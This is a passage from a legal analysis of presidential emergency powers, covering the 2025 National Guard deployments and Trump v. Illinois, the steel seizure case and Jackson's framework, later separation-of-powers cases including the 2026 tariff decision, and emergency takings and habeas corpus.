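Under section 251, a state can ask for help against an insurrection. Under section 252, the President can act without a request when unlawful obstruction or rebellion makes it "impracticable" to enforce federal law through the courts. Section 253 covers violence or conspiracies that obstruct federal law, or that deprive people of their constitutional rights when the state fails to protect them. The Department of Justice's *Law Relating to Civil Disturbances* (1975), which refers to these provisions by their old numbers, notes that Presidents have customarily cited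 all three grounds at once.

The Act requires a public proclamation before the President uses troops under it, but Rehnquist advised that the protective power requires none. This probably explains part of the protective power's appeal, because the President can send soldiers without publicly declaring that ordinary law enforcement has broken down. However, he then acts without authority from Congress and must limit the soldiers to protective work.

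### The troop deployments of 2025

In the summer of 2025, President Trump sent Marines and National Guard troops to Los Angeles during large protests against immigration enforcement. The Guard descends from the state militias and normally answers to the governors. A general testified that the Marines had guarded only federal buildings, while the Guard had protected immigration officers in the streets, according to a Department of Justice letter to the Supreme Court (2025).

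On 4 October Trump called up 300 members of the Illinois National Guard to protect federal staff and property in and around Chicago, and Texas Guard members followed the next day. He relied on a statute, section 12406(3), which lets him take control of the Guard when he is unable to execute federal law with the "regular forces". Illinois and Chicago sued, and a trial judge blocked both the call-up and the deployment. The appeals court let the President keep control of the Guard but not deploy it.

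The government took the case to the Supreme Court, which asked both sides what "regular forces" meant. The government said the term meant the civilian officers who normally enforce the law. Illinois (2025) said it meant the regular military, although it had agreed with the government in the lower courts. In a second letter, the Department of Justice (2025) argued that Trump would win even if the term meant the regular military. It cited *Neagle* and *Debs* to argue that he had inherent authority to send regular soldiers to protect federal officers. It added that soldiers doing this would not be executing the laws, and that the Constitution authorised it in any case.

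On 23 December the Supreme Court ruled against the government in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), a short unsigned order. It thought that "regular forces" probably meant the military. The President could therefore call up the Guard under section 12406(3) only if he was unable to execute the laws with regular soldiers, and that condition probably applied only where soldiers could lawfully execute the laws. The Posse Comitatus Act usually forbids them to do so. Trump had not invoked the Insurrection Act or any other statutory exception, so the government could rely only on the protective power. But the government also insisted that protecting people was not executing the laws. If so, the Court said, it was hard to see how the Guard could be executing the laws when it did the same work.

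OLC had separated protection from law enforcement to get around one statute, and the same distinction then prevented the President from relying on another. The Court did not say whether the distinction was correct or whether the protective power exists in the form the government claimed. It was deciding only whether to suspend a temporary order, and it also left open whether judges may review the President's findings.

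Justice Kavanaugh agreed with the result for a narrower reason: Trump did not appear to have decided that the regular military couldn't do the job. He worried that, under the Court's order, the President presumably couldn't use section 12406(3) to call in the Guard even if a mob were about to storm the federal courthouse in Philadelphia, the local police were outnumbered, and regular troops couldn't get there in time. In a footnote he added that the order did not disturb the President's "long-asserted Article II authority" to protect federal personnel and property with regular troops. "Long-asserted" is accurate, because it describes a claim by Presidents rather than a holding of the Court. Kavanaugh also expected that Presidents might now use regular soldiers more often than the Guard.

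Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, would have allowed the deployment. He read *Neagle* and *Debs* as recognising inherent authority to protect judges, commerce and the mail, and objected that the majority never explained why that authority wasn't enough. He cited government evidence that more than 30 federal officers had been injured by early October. He thought it made no sense that the statute might let the Guard arrest immigrants but not guard a building, since Americans have always distrusted soldiers as police but accepted them as guards. But he declined to express "a definite view" on the larger questions. Justice Gorsuch dissented separately because he wanted to decide the case on the arguments the two sides had preserved. The questions he left open included how much inherent authority the President has to use the Guard for protection, and whether professional soldiers may ever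 enforce the law at home.

The Insurrection Act would very likely cover a mob attacking a federal court, so Kavanaugh's Philadelphia example is less alarming than it looks. The order would matter more to a President who wants to use the Guard in a disturbance he isn't prepared to call an insurrection or a serious obstruction of federal law.

Bloomberg Government reported in *Conservative Justices Split on Denying Trump Guard Deployment* (2025) that judges had blocked similar deployments in Los Angeles, Memphis and Portland, while an order against the Washington deployment was on hold. After the ruling, Trump announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago. In the *Motion seeking summary affirmance and vacatur of partial stay pending appeal* (2026), filed on 12 January, the challengers asked the appeal court to uphold the trial judge's order without further argument.

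### Private hospitals, grids and banks

Private owners run many of the country's hospitals, most of its electricity supply and nearly all of its banks. A cyberattack by people or an AI system could do enormous harm without touching federal property.

OLC considered a similar problem in 1972, when dockworkers on the Pacific coast seemed likely to strike again if a federal board cut their pay rise. The Justice Department's civil division asked whether troops could do the dockworkers' jobs. Erickson (1972), in *Use of Federal Forces to Perform the Functions of the Pacific Coast Longshoremen*, replied that there was "no tenable legal basis" for using them this way. He relied mainly on the steel seizure case of 1952, which rejected a presidential takeover of private industry. He also thought the broad language in *Neagle* and *Debs* had lost much of its force, since both cases involved violence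 or the threat of it and later law had narrowed them.

Erickson explained that President Nixon could use the National Guard to keep the mail moving during the postal strike of March 1970 because delivering the mail is a "peculiarly federal function" and statutes required its prompt delivery. Loading private cargo, by contrast, was not federal work, and no statute required the President to get it done. The severity of the strike did not matter either, because the President's powers to use troops and execute the laws, Erickson wrote, "do not ordinarily expand in relation to the degree of the emergency".

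The memo is about replacing workers, which is a greater intrusion than guarding a building against attackers. But OLC was cautious about simple obstruction too. When farmers planned to block roads at the Canadian border, it advised in *Use of Potatoes to Block the Maine-Canada Border* that blocking a state highway isn't usually a federal concern. The federal government generally steps in only when disorder is more than the state can control or threatens federal rights.

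On this reasoning, the protective power would cover a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, which is federal property with federal staff. It probably wouldn't cover a private hospital across the street. A private power line that supplies a military base falls between the two. Erickson conceded in a footnote that a dock strike might hold up some mail and defence supplies, and a President could similarly argue that defending the line defends the base. That would be a decent argument for guarding the line but a poor one for taking over the electricity company. A government lawyer could also point out that banks handle federal taxes and benefit payments, but nearly every large business supports some federal function. If that were enough, the protective power would cover most of the economy, which would defeat Monaghan's limit.

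*Debs* gives the government its best argument for protecting private infrastructure. The railways in that case were private, but the Court let the government act because they carried mail and interstate commerce. Electricity also crosses state lines under federal regulation, so the government could ask a court to order people to stop obstructing the grid. It would need a judge's agreement and a defendant. A court could imprison Debs, but if an AI system were doing the damage, the order would have to be addressed to the people or companies running it, and it would do little good if nobody knew who they were.

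## How far did the steel seizure case limit presidential power?

When Erickson advised in 1972 that troops could not load private cargo, he relied mainly on *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from running the country's steel mills. It is the leading decision on inherent authority, and lawyers on both sides of later disputes cite it. It established that a President can't take over a private industry when Congress has considered giving him that power and declined. It settled much less about what he may do when Congress has never considered the matter, because the six Justices who ruled against Truman each wrote a separate opinion.

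### The strike and the seizure

American troops had been fighting in Korea since the summer of 1950, though Congress had not declared war. Truman proclaimed a national emergency that December. A year later, the steelworkers' contracts were about to expire and their union planned to strike. Truman referred the dispute to the federal Wage Stabilization Board, which could recommend terms but not impose them, and the workers stayed on the job while it deliberated. In March 1952 the Board proposed terms that the union accepted and the companies rejected. The union then called a nationwide strike for one minute past midnight on 9 April.

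A few hours before the strike deadline, Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to manage the mills for the government. Nobody had attacked the mills or broken the law. Truman could probably have avoided the strike by letting the companies raise their prices steeply, but he believed this would wreck his programme to control inflation.

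Truman reported to Congress the next morning. He wrote that government operation of the mills was "thoroughly distasteful" to him, described other courses that Congress might prefer, and offered to help with legislation, though he didn't think Congress needed to act immediately. On 21 April he wrote again to say that Congress could reject what he had done, but it took no action.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued Sawyer. On 30 April a trial judge ordered him to stop holding the mills, but an appeals court suspended that order the same day. The Supreme Court heard argument within two weeks and ruled six to three against the government on 2 June. The steelworkers then went on strike for 53 days.

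### What Congress had refused in 1947

Truman's main legal difficulty was the Taft-Hartley Act, which Congress had passed in 1947 after serious telephone and coal strikes. The Act let the President ask a court to delay a dangerous strike for up to 80 days while the two sides negotiated. If that failed, he had to report to Congress. The House had considered letting the President seize an industry when a stoppage threatened public health or security, but it rejected the proposal by more than three to one. Senator Robert Taft said that Congress could pass an emergency law if a particular strike required one, and that he was unwilling to authorize seizures before then.

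Truman vetoed the bill, complaining among other things that it would force him to hand such disputes over to Congress, but Congress overrode his veto. In 1952 his lawyers argued that he had complied with the Act in substance, because the Wage Stabilization Board had delayed the strike for 99 days. But even full compliance would not have allowed him to seize the mills, because the Act contained no seizure power.

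Two other statutes allowed the President to take over private property, on conditions that Truman had not met. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government could go to court to compel an owner to sell or lease what it needed. The government called this procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Under the Selective Service Act of 1948, the government could order military goods from a manufacturer and seize the plant if the goods did not arrive. Justice Tom Clark remarked that the government had never explained why it did not use this law. He noted that during the First World War officials had served a compulsory order on a Pennsylvania company and seized its plant the same day. Truman therefore had a fast and lawful way to take at least some of the mills, which makes it harder to defend his order as his only option.

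### Black and Douglas on making law

Justice Hugo Black wrote the opinion of the Court, which four other Justices joined. He wrote that the President's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The government did not claim that any statute authorised the seizure, so Black turned to Article II. He accepted that military commanders may have broad powers where armies are fighting, but he would not extend them to taking private property to keep a labour dispute from stopping production. He thought the Take Care Clause counted against Truman, because a duty to carry out the laws implies that someone else makes them.

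Justice Black thought Truman's order read like a statute. It gave reasons for a policy, set rules to carry it out, and told an official to write more rules. Black concluded that only Congress could make such a law. Even if earlier Presidents had seized businesses without Congress's permission, he wrote, Congress had not lost its power to make laws.

Read literally, Black's opinion leaves the President no inherent authority over private property in a domestic emergency, however serious. But its rule works only if judges can distinguish making law from carrying it out, and Black offered little guidance beyond pointing to the form of Truman's order. He also didn't mention *Neagle*, in which the Court had upheld the Attorney General's instruction to guard Justice Field even though that instruction, like Truman's order, pursued a policy that no statute prescribed.

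Justice William Douglas joined Black's opinion but also argued that only Congress can authorise a seizure, or make one lawful by ratifying it later. When the government takes over a factory, even for a week, the Fifth Amendment obliges it to compensate the owner, and only Congress can raise the revenue. Douglas accepted that this might lead to a stalemate if the President and Congress disagreed in an emergency. But he warned that while a "kindly President" was using the power to raise wages, another might use it to hold them down.

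Douglas's argument is easier to apply than Black's but narrower. It deals with the government taking property and is much less relevant to an order that only forbids a company to do something. Douglas also put wartime seizures connected with military operations in a different category.

### Jackson's three categories

The government's chief precedent came from Justice Robert Jackson's time as Franklin Roosevelt's Attorney General. In June 1941, six months before the United States entered the Second World War, Roosevelt seized a strike-bound aircraft plant in California. Jackson replied that the plant was full of government-owned machinery, that its owners had practically consented to the seizure, and that Congress had already authorised seizures of plants that refused defence orders. In any case, he wrote, "earlier partisan advocacy" should not bind him as a judge.

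Courts now follow Jackson's concurring opinion more than Black's. He began from the idea that a President's powers are not fixed and that they grow or shrink according to what Congress has done. He distinguished three situations:

- Congress has expressly or impliedly authorised the act. The President's authority is then at its maximum, because he has his own powers plus everything that Congress can delegate. If a court still strikes the act down, this usually means that the federal government as a whole lacks the power.
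- Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. The President can rely only on his own powers, but there is "a zone of twilight" in which he and Congress may both have authority, or in which nobody is certain who has it. Congress's inaction may then enable or even invite him to act, at least in practice.
- The act is incompatible with what Congress has expressly or impliedly decided. The President's power is then "at its lowest ebb". He keeps only his own constitutional powers minus any powers that Congress has over the subject.

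In the last case, subtracting Congress's powers leaves the President very little. Congress can regulate commerce, supply the armed forces and spend money, so it has some power over nearly every domestic measure a President might want to take. He therefore wins only if the Constitution gives him exclusive power over the subject, so that Congress may not interfere at all.

Jackson found Truman's case easy to classify. The government admitted that Congress had not authorised the seizure. Congress had not been silent either, because it had passed three laws about such situations and Truman had followed none of them. The government could therefore win only by showing that the President alone had power over the seizure of strike-bound industries.

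Jackson examined the clauses the government relied on and concluded that none gave the president the power it claimed. The government argued in its brief that the Vesting Clause granted "all the executive powers of which the Government is capable". Jackson replied that if this were true, it was hard to see why the framers had also bothered to list trifling powers, such as asking department heads for written opinions.

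Jackson was more troubled by the government's argument about the war. Truman had sent troops to Korea on his own authority, and his lawyers claimed this gave him the power to secure steel for them. Jackson thought no doctrine could be "more sinister and alarming" than one that let a President enlarge his power at home by sending soldiers abroad. He would give the President the widest latitude in using armed force against the outside world, but none when he turned it inward because of a lawful dispute between industry and labour. He made an exception for rebellion, so his reasoning doesn't conflict with Lincoln's blockade.

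The government's last argument was that necessity created the power. Jackson answered that Germany's constitution after the First World War had let its president suspend individual rights in an emergency, and that governments used this power more than 250 times in 13 years before Hitler had the rights suspended for good. The executives of Britain and France also had emergency powers, but their parliaments had granted those powers and could end them. Jackson concluded that emergency powers are safe only when somebody other than the executive controls them. He saw no need for a President to have them without a statute, since Congress had granted such powers easily and often, and the Attorney General had counted 99 of them in 1939.

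Jackson's scheme is weakest where Congress has been silent. He called his grouping "somewhat over-simplified", and he predicted that the outcome in this zone of twilight would probably depend on "the imperatives of events" rather than abstract legal theory. That may well be true, but it gives a President's lawyer very little to go on in the cases where the law is most uncertain.

### When does practice count as consent?

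Justice Felix Frankfurter thought judges should read the Constitution together with the way the government has actually worked. If Presidents have done something systematically for a long time, and Congress has known about it and never questioned it, the practice may become a "gloss" on the words "executive Power". Lawyers call this acquiescence, meaning that such silence from Congress can count as consent.

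Frankfurter's model was *United States v. Midwest Oil* (1915). In 1909 President Taft closed more than three million acres of public land in California and Wyoming to new oil claims, because private drillers were rapidly draining oil that the navy would need. The Supreme Court upheld his order, although it seemed to violate a statute that opened oil lands to anyone who wanted to prospect on them. Presidents had already withdrawn public land temporarily 252 times over 80 years, and Congress had never repudiated the practice. The Court compared the President to an agent managing an owner's land. If the owner knows what the agent is doing and lets him continue for decades, other people may assume the owner agrees.

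The comparison works because the land belonged to the United States, whereas the steel mills did not, and Frankfurter found no comparable history of seizing them. Lincoln had taken over railways, but in a war zone, and Congress had ratified it. Woodrow Wilson had claimed statutory authority for all eleven of his seizures of industrial plants. Roosevelt had carried out twelve seizures before Congress passed a wartime seizure law in 1943, but three had a basis in existing statutes and six followed the declaration of war. The other three all took place between June and December 1941, and Frankfurter thought three isolated cases were far too few to amount to a comparable history.

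He also counted at least 16 times since 1916 when Congress had granted the power to seize, always with limits on the purpose, the duration or the procedure. He took this to show that Congress regarded seizure as a drastic power and would not have left Presidents free to use it without its approval.

The Court took a more generous view of acquiescence in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979 and took hostages. President Carter responded by freezing Iranian property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the President control transactions involving foreign-owned property during a declared emergency. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm, was suing Iran for about $3.4 million it said it was owed. In January 1981 Carter obtained the hostages' release by agreeing, among other things, to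 end such lawsuits and send the claims to an international tribunal. President Reagan then suspended the claims in American courts, and the firm argued that he had no power to do this.

Justice Rehnquist, who had been Jackson's law clerk when the Court decided the steel case, wrote the opinion. He held that IEEPA authorised the President to cancel the court orders that creditors had obtained against Iranian property and to return the property to Iran. He found no statute that authorised suspending the lawsuits, but he upheld the suspension because Congress had passed related laws giving the President wide discretion in such crises and had long accepted that Presidents settle citizens' claims against foreign governments. Presidents had made at least ten such settlements since 1952. Congress had also held hearings on the Iranian deal without passing even a resolution against it.

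Rehnquist insisted that the ruling was narrow, and in 2026 the official summary of the Court's tariff decision called the ruling "exceedingly narrow". Even so, it is hard to reconcile with Frankfurter's reasoning. IEEPA listed many powers, but suspending lawsuits was not among them. Frankfurter might have said that Congress had left it out on purpose, but Rehnquist treated the surrounding laws as an invitation to act. He also suggested that presidential acts fall along a spectrum between congressional approval and prohibition instead of fitting neatly into Jackson's three categories. The history of claims settlements makes his conclusion reasonable, but a President with weaker historical support could try to use the same method.

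### How much emergency power the Justices left open

Justice Harold Burton joined Black's opinion but wrote separately that the steel dispute was not comparable to "an imminent invasion or threatened attack". He left open what the President could do in such a catastrophe. He decided the case on the ground that Congress had prescribed a procedure for this kind of strike and reserved to itself the power to authorize seizures.

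Clark agreed only with the result. As Truman's Attorney General in 1949, he had told a Senate committee that the President's inherent power to deal with national emergencies was "exceedingly great", and he had not changed his mind. He wrote that the Constitution gives the President extensive authority in "grave and imperative" emergencies, and that it did not matter to him whether this authority was called inherent, residual or something else. Clark thought the President must follow any procedures Congress has laid down for the kind of crisis at hand, but that if there are none, the President's power depends on how serious the situation is. He took this rule from Marshall's opinion in *Little v. Barreme*, the case of the *Flying Fish*.

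Chief Justice Fred Vinson dissented, joined by Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton. He pointed out that the companies had not contested the facts. The Secretary of Defense had sworn that 35 per cent of the output of one type of steel went into ammunition, and 80 per cent of that ammunition was going to Korea. Congress had appropriated $130 billion for American defence and military aid since the war began, and Vinson argued that Truman was saving these programmes from collapse until Congress could act. He cited Presidents, above all Lincoln, who had acted first and won approval later. He wrote that Black's view left the President powerless just when the need for action might be most pressing.

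The dissent is strongest on the facts and in its observation that Truman told Congress at once and invited it to overrule him. But that invitation shifted the burden onto Congress. In 1947 Congress had told the President to ask if he needed to seize an industry. Truman instead seized the industry first and told Congress to object if it disagreed, which was much harder for Congress because he could veto its objection. Congress was also in session. Frankfurter quoted a senator who had promised in 1950 that during the emergency Congress would take only short recesses and would be "readily available" if a serious stoppage threatened.

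The number of Justices who rejected emergency power altogether depends on what counts as rejecting it. *Youngstown Sheet & Tube CO. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*, an encyclopedia entry by Fisher, identifies only Black and Douglas as insisting that a President have specific authority from the Constitution or a statute before seizing private property. Clark and the three dissenters plainly believed that the President had some emergency power of his own. Frankfurter and Burton left the question open. Frankfurter expressly did not decide whether a President could act when Congress had passed no relevant law, or whether he could order a short seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it.

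Jackson's position is the hardest to classify. He rejected a general power to act out of necessity about as firmly as Black did, but he also allowed that a President may act on his own responsibility when Congress has been silent. Seven of the nine Justices therefore left at least some room for presidential action without a statute, though only four said that an emergency itself gives the President such power. A lawyer who cites *Youngstown* for the view that emergencies never add to presidential power has the support of only two Justices. But lawyers defending a President must deal with the agreement of all six Justices in the majority, including Clark, that Truman could not ignore what Congress had laid down.

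### Hamdan, Medellín and Zivotofsky

The Court has since adopted Jackson's scheme as its usual framework, mostly in cases about war and foreign affairs. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), Osama bin Laden's former driver challenged the military commissions that President George W. Bush had set up to try suspected terrorists after the attacks of September 2001. The government argued that the President could create the commissions on his own authority. Justice Stevens, writing for the Court, did not decide whether he could. Stevens cited Jackson and wrote that even if the President had this power, he could not disregard limits that Congress had validly placed on it. Congress had passed a code of military justice that required the commissions' rules to match those of ordinary military courts as far as practicable, and the rules did not meet that requirement.

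The Court ruled against President Bush while American troops were fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq, so his military role was not enough to justify his actions. But Justice Breyer observed that Bush could return to Congress for the authority he wanted, and within months Congress passed a law authorising new commissions.

In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), Bush lost on a point of foreign policy. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder without telling him, as a treaty required, that he could contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider his case and those of 50 other Mexicans, and Bush told state courts to comply. Chief Justice Roberts held that courts could not enforce the treaty obligations without an act of Congress, and that this implied a refusal to let the President enforce them alone.

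The government also relied on *Dames & Moore* and the long history of Presidents settling international claims. Chief Justice Roberts answered that no President had ever settled one by giving orders to state courts. The decision stretches the idea of congressional refusal quite far, because the Court inferred a refusal from the legal character of a treaty. In the steel seizure case, Congress had debated and rejected seizure in 1947.

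A President did defeat a statute in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015). Congress had let Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded as their birthplace in their passports. Presidents of both parties refused to apply the law, because the United States did not then recognise any country's sovereignty over the city. Justice Kennedy accepted that the President was acting against Congress's will and so had to show that his power was exclusive. He held that the power to recognise foreign governments was exclusive to the President. He drew it from the clause about receiving ambassadors and from the President's role in making treaties and appointing ambassadors, and he reasoned that the country needed a single policy on which governments it recognised.

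In dissent, Roberts wrote that the Court had never before accepted a President's direct defiance of an act of Congress in foreign affairs. The government won less than it had hoped, since Kennedy refused to endorse a broader claim that the President controls all diplomatic relations.

Outside foreign affairs, Presidents have had more success against statutes that protect officials from dismissal. Jackson's example of the weakest kind of presidential claim was *Humphrey's Executor*, but *Trump v. Slaughter* has since overruled that case, so his example now supports the President. *Slaughter* adds to the list of exclusive presidential powers, but it concerns control over the government's own staff and gives no direct support to a claim that Congress cannot limit the President's power over private companies.

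### The tariff case of 2026

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court considered how much power an emergency statute gives a President when he has no inherent power to rely on. Early in 2025, President Trump declared national emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under IEEPA. The tariffs were 25 per cent on most Canadian and Mexican imports and at least 10 per cent on goods from all trading partners. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent at one point. Several small businesses and twelve states sued.

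The government conceded that the President has no inherent authority to impose tariffs in peacetime. Roberts wrote that it had to concede this, because the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress and no part of it to the executive. The government also did not defend the tariffs as a use of the President's war powers. Their legality therefore depended on IEEPA, which lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property.

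The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that these words did not include a power to tax. IEEPA lists many things a President may do to foreign property, such as blocking or prohibiting transactions, but it does not mention tariffs or duties. The government could not identify any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. In half a century, no earlier President had used IEEPA to impose a tariff.

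The majority split over how suspicious judges should be of vague grants of power. Roberts, joined only by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, applied the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress for measures of very great economic or political importance. He refused to exempt emergency statutes, quoting Jackson's warning that emergencies can be a "ready pretext for usurpation". He also noted that when Congress lets Presidents impose tariffs, it uses words like "duty" and usually adds limits, such as capping them at 15 per cent and 150 days. Frankfurter had made much the same argument based on the 16 seizure statutes. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson (who joined the Court in 2022) thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough to reject the tariffs.

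The government conceded only that the President has no inherent power to tax in peacetime, a power the Constitution expressly assigns to Congress. Roberts accepted that the President has some independent powers in foreign affairs. But Congress's power over commerce is just as express as its power to tax, so anyone who claims that the President has inherent authority to regulate a business will have to explain why the same concession shouldn't apply. A President who reads an emergency statute too broadly may also find that he has no authority at all.

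### How to tell whether Congress has approved, stayed silent or refused

Using Jackson's scheme requires deciding which of its situations applies, and the cases suggest starting with a precise description of the President's act. In *Medellín*, the act could be described as settling an international claim, which presidents had done for decades, or as giving orders to state courts, which had no past practice to support it. Government lawyers tend to choose the broader description and challengers the narrower one, and the side whose description the court accepts often wins the case.

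The next step is to look for a statute that authorises the act and check whether the President has met its conditions. Two laws allowed seizures, but Truman had not met their conditions, so both counted against him. A statute's general wording may be enough to authorise a modest measure, or one like those earlier Presidents have taken under the same law, but it is a poor basis for a new and very large measure, at least if that measure involves taxation.

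The next step is to check whether Congress has refused the President the power. An outright ban is the clearest refusal, but Congress can also refuse by setting a procedure or limit that the President then ignores, as happened in *Little* and *Hamdan*. A rejected proposal is weaker evidence, because members vote against bills for many reasons and most bills die without a vote. The 1947 vote carried weight because Congress had debated seizure thoroughly and then passed a law that dealt with the same emergencies in another way.

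If no statute indicates whether the President may act, courts ask whether Congress has acquiesced. They look at how often and for how long Presidents have done the same thing, whether Congress knew, and whether anybody objected. Congress's silence after the event carries much less weight if Congress had already decided the matter. That is why Truman got no help from Congress's silence in the nearly eight weeks after he reported the seizure. In *Dames & Moore*, Congress's failure to object helped the President because no earlier law had ruled out what he did.

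If Congress has refused to grant a power, the President has to show that it belongs to him alone. The Court has accepted that claim for recognising foreign governments and dismissing executive officers, but never for controlling private industry. Whether an AI laboratory is enough like a steel mill for that to matter is a separate question.

These steps still require judgment. In 1952 Vinson and Frankfurter read the same statutes and disagreed. Vinson thought the President had a duty to rescue the defence programmes in them, while Frankfurter thought Congress had deliberately withheld the power to seize the mills. The question is harder when Congress never thought about the danger, because no practice can have built up around it and there may be no rejected bill to cite. Frankfurter accepted that judges may draw an intention from general language when Congress "has not addressed itself to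 a specific situation", which would help a President who relied on a broad old statute against a new threat. But in the tariff case Roberts and two other Justices required clear statutory language for measures of great importance, even in an emergency. The Court has not decided which approach would apply to a sudden physical threat.

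## Which individual rights still bind the President in an emergency?

Nearly all individual rights still bind the President in an emergency, although the emergency often changes what a right requires. The steel companies won in 1952 because Truman had no power to take their mills. People can also win when the President does have the power to act, if he uses it in a way that violates their constitutional rights. Congress can often pass a statute giving the President a power he lacks, but it can't repeal the Bill of Rights by statute.

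Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes gave the standard statement on emergencies in *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934). During the Depression, Minnesota let its courts postpone foreclosures, and a lender argued that this violated the Constitution's ban on state laws that impair contracts. Hughes wrote that "emergency does not create power" or remove the limits on power, but that it may be the occasion for using an existing power. The Court upheld the law by five votes to four, partly because it was temporary and made owners pay a reasonable rent in the meantime. The emergency therefore helped to justify a law that might have failed in ordinary times, even though lawyers like to quote the first half of Hughes's statement against Presidents. The case also concerned a state legislature, so it doesn't show what Article II contains.

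### When the government uses private property

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use but requires it to pay "just compensation." When people argue about emergency takings, they therefore argue mostly about whether the officer could have waited and who pays.

Manuel Harmony, a New York merchant, left Missouri in May 1846 to sell goods in northern Mexico, before he knew that the United States and Mexico were at war. The army let him follow it and trade in the places it occupied. When he decided to go no further, Colonel Doniphan told Lieutenant Colonel David Mitchell to force Harmony to join a march on the city of Chihuahua, about 300 miles away. The troops used Harmony's wagons and mules in a battle, and the Mexican authorities later confiscated the goods he had to leave behind. He sued Mitchell personally and won $90,806.

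The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award in *Mitchell v. Harmony* (December term, 1851). Chief Justice Roger Taney accepted that an officer may take private property to supply his troops or keep it from the enemy, but only if the danger is "immediate and impending" or the need is so urgent that the civil authorities would act too late. The Attorney General had argued that a commander's honest decision should protect him from a lawsuit, as it would protect a judge. Taney answered that the officer also had to prove what the emergency was, and a jury would decide whether it was pressing enough.

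Taney did require the jury to judge the danger as it reasonably appeared to the officer at the time, so an officer who acts on credible intelligence is not liable if it later turns out to be false. This didn't help Mitchell, because nobody had threatened the camp and Doniphan wanted the property for a distant expedition. Doniphan's order did not excuse Mitchell either, just as the Navy Secretary's order had not excused Captain Little.

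If the emergency is real, the government rather than the officer must pay the owner. In *United States v. Russell* (1871), the U.S. Supreme Court considered three steamboats that army quartermasters had ordered into service during the Civil War, for periods of a few weeks to two months, citing "imperative military necessity". Justice Nathan Clifford repeated Taney's test and added that the officers must have no other source of supply. He found that the officers had met the test and so had done nothing wrong, but that the government had made an implied promise to pay the owner, who received $41,355.

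The government may owe compensation for seizing a business even if it leaves the owner's managers in place. In May 1943 President Roosevelt ordered the seizure of coal mines to avert a national strike. Officials made the managers act as the government's agents, fly the American flag and put up signs reading "United States Property!" In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), all nine Justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that this was a taking, but they disagreed about the money owed. The company had lost $36,129 in the five months of federal control, and a lower court had awarded it only $2,241, the part of the loss that came mainly from a pay rise the government had ordered.

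Four Justices thought the government had become the proprietor and should normally bear the business's losses. Justice Stanley Reed thought the government owed only for losses it had caused, which was enough to uphold the award. The other four would have awarded nothing. A failing business can therefore win the constitutional argument and still collect very little. A year later Justice Douglas, who had sided with the company, cited the government's duty to pay in arguing that only Congress could authorise the steel seizure.

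### When the government destroys it

The government may owe nothing if it destroys property to avert a danger. In December 1941, as Japanese forces advanced on Manila, the American army told the oil companies there by letter that it had "requisitioned" their depots. On New Year's Eve, as Japanese troops entered the city, army engineers burned the remaining fuel and wrecked the equipment. After the war the government paid for the fuel and vehicles that the army had used or destroyed, but refused to pay for the depots themselves.

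In *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* (1952), the companies conceded that the army had been entitled to destroy their Manila depots and asked only for compensation. The Supreme Court ruled against them by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Vinson distinguished *Mitchell* and *Russell* because the army had taken property in those cases to use it, whereas in Manila it only wanted to keep the enemy from using the depots. He relied on an old common-law rule that officials may pull down a few houses to stop a fire from spreading without owing the owners compensation. In a footnote, he recounted that half of London burned in 1666 after the Lord Mayor, fearing a lawsuit, refused to order forty wooden houses pulled down.

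Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, agreed that the army could destroy the depots but thought the public should bear the cost. He reasoned that the army had used the depots to help win the war as surely as if it had requisitioned food. His objection has force, because a government that must pay for what it uses but not for what it destroys has a financial reason to destroy. Vinson's best answer was that the depots were about to fall into Japanese hands anyway, and that the companies would plainly have had no claim if the army had bombed them a day later. That answer is much weaker when the owner would otherwise have kept the property.

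An order to stop using property falls somewhere between the two. During the Second World War, the government closed gold mines so that the miners would move to more useful work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the mine owners nothing because it had neither occupied nor used the mines.

### Arrest, detention and military trial

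A prisoner usually wants release more than money, and habeas corpus is the main protection for a prisoner seeking release. Lincoln suspended it in Baltimore on 27 April 1861 because he feared for the safety of Washington, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington in *Ex Parte Merryman*. A month later soldiers took John Merryman, a supporter of secession, from his bed at two in the morning and locked him in Fort McHenry. They accused him of treason and of belonging to an armed company hostile to the government.

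Taney, who also heard cases in Maryland, ordered the fort's commander to bring Merryman to court. The commander instead sent a colonel with a letter in which he claimed the President's authority to suspend the writ. Taney then ordered the commander's arrest for contempt, but the marshal who went to the fort could not get past the gate. Taney said the marshal could legally summon citizens to help him, but excused him from trying because the army was obviously stronger.

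In *Ex parte Merryman*, a federal circuit court case in Maryland, Taney held that only Congress may suspend habeas corpus, because the clause that allows suspension appears in Article I, among the limits on Congress's powers. He pointed out that Jefferson had asked Congress for a suspension during Aaron Burr's conspiracy, and that nobody in the debate suggested the President could order one himself. Lincoln ignored the ruling, as *The Perils of Executive Power* recounts, and argued in a message to Congress that the Constitution doesn't say who may suspend the writ and that the framers could not have meant a rebellion to run its course until Congress met. Congress authorised suspension by statute in March 1863. Taney has the better argument from the text, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether the President may suspend the writ alone.

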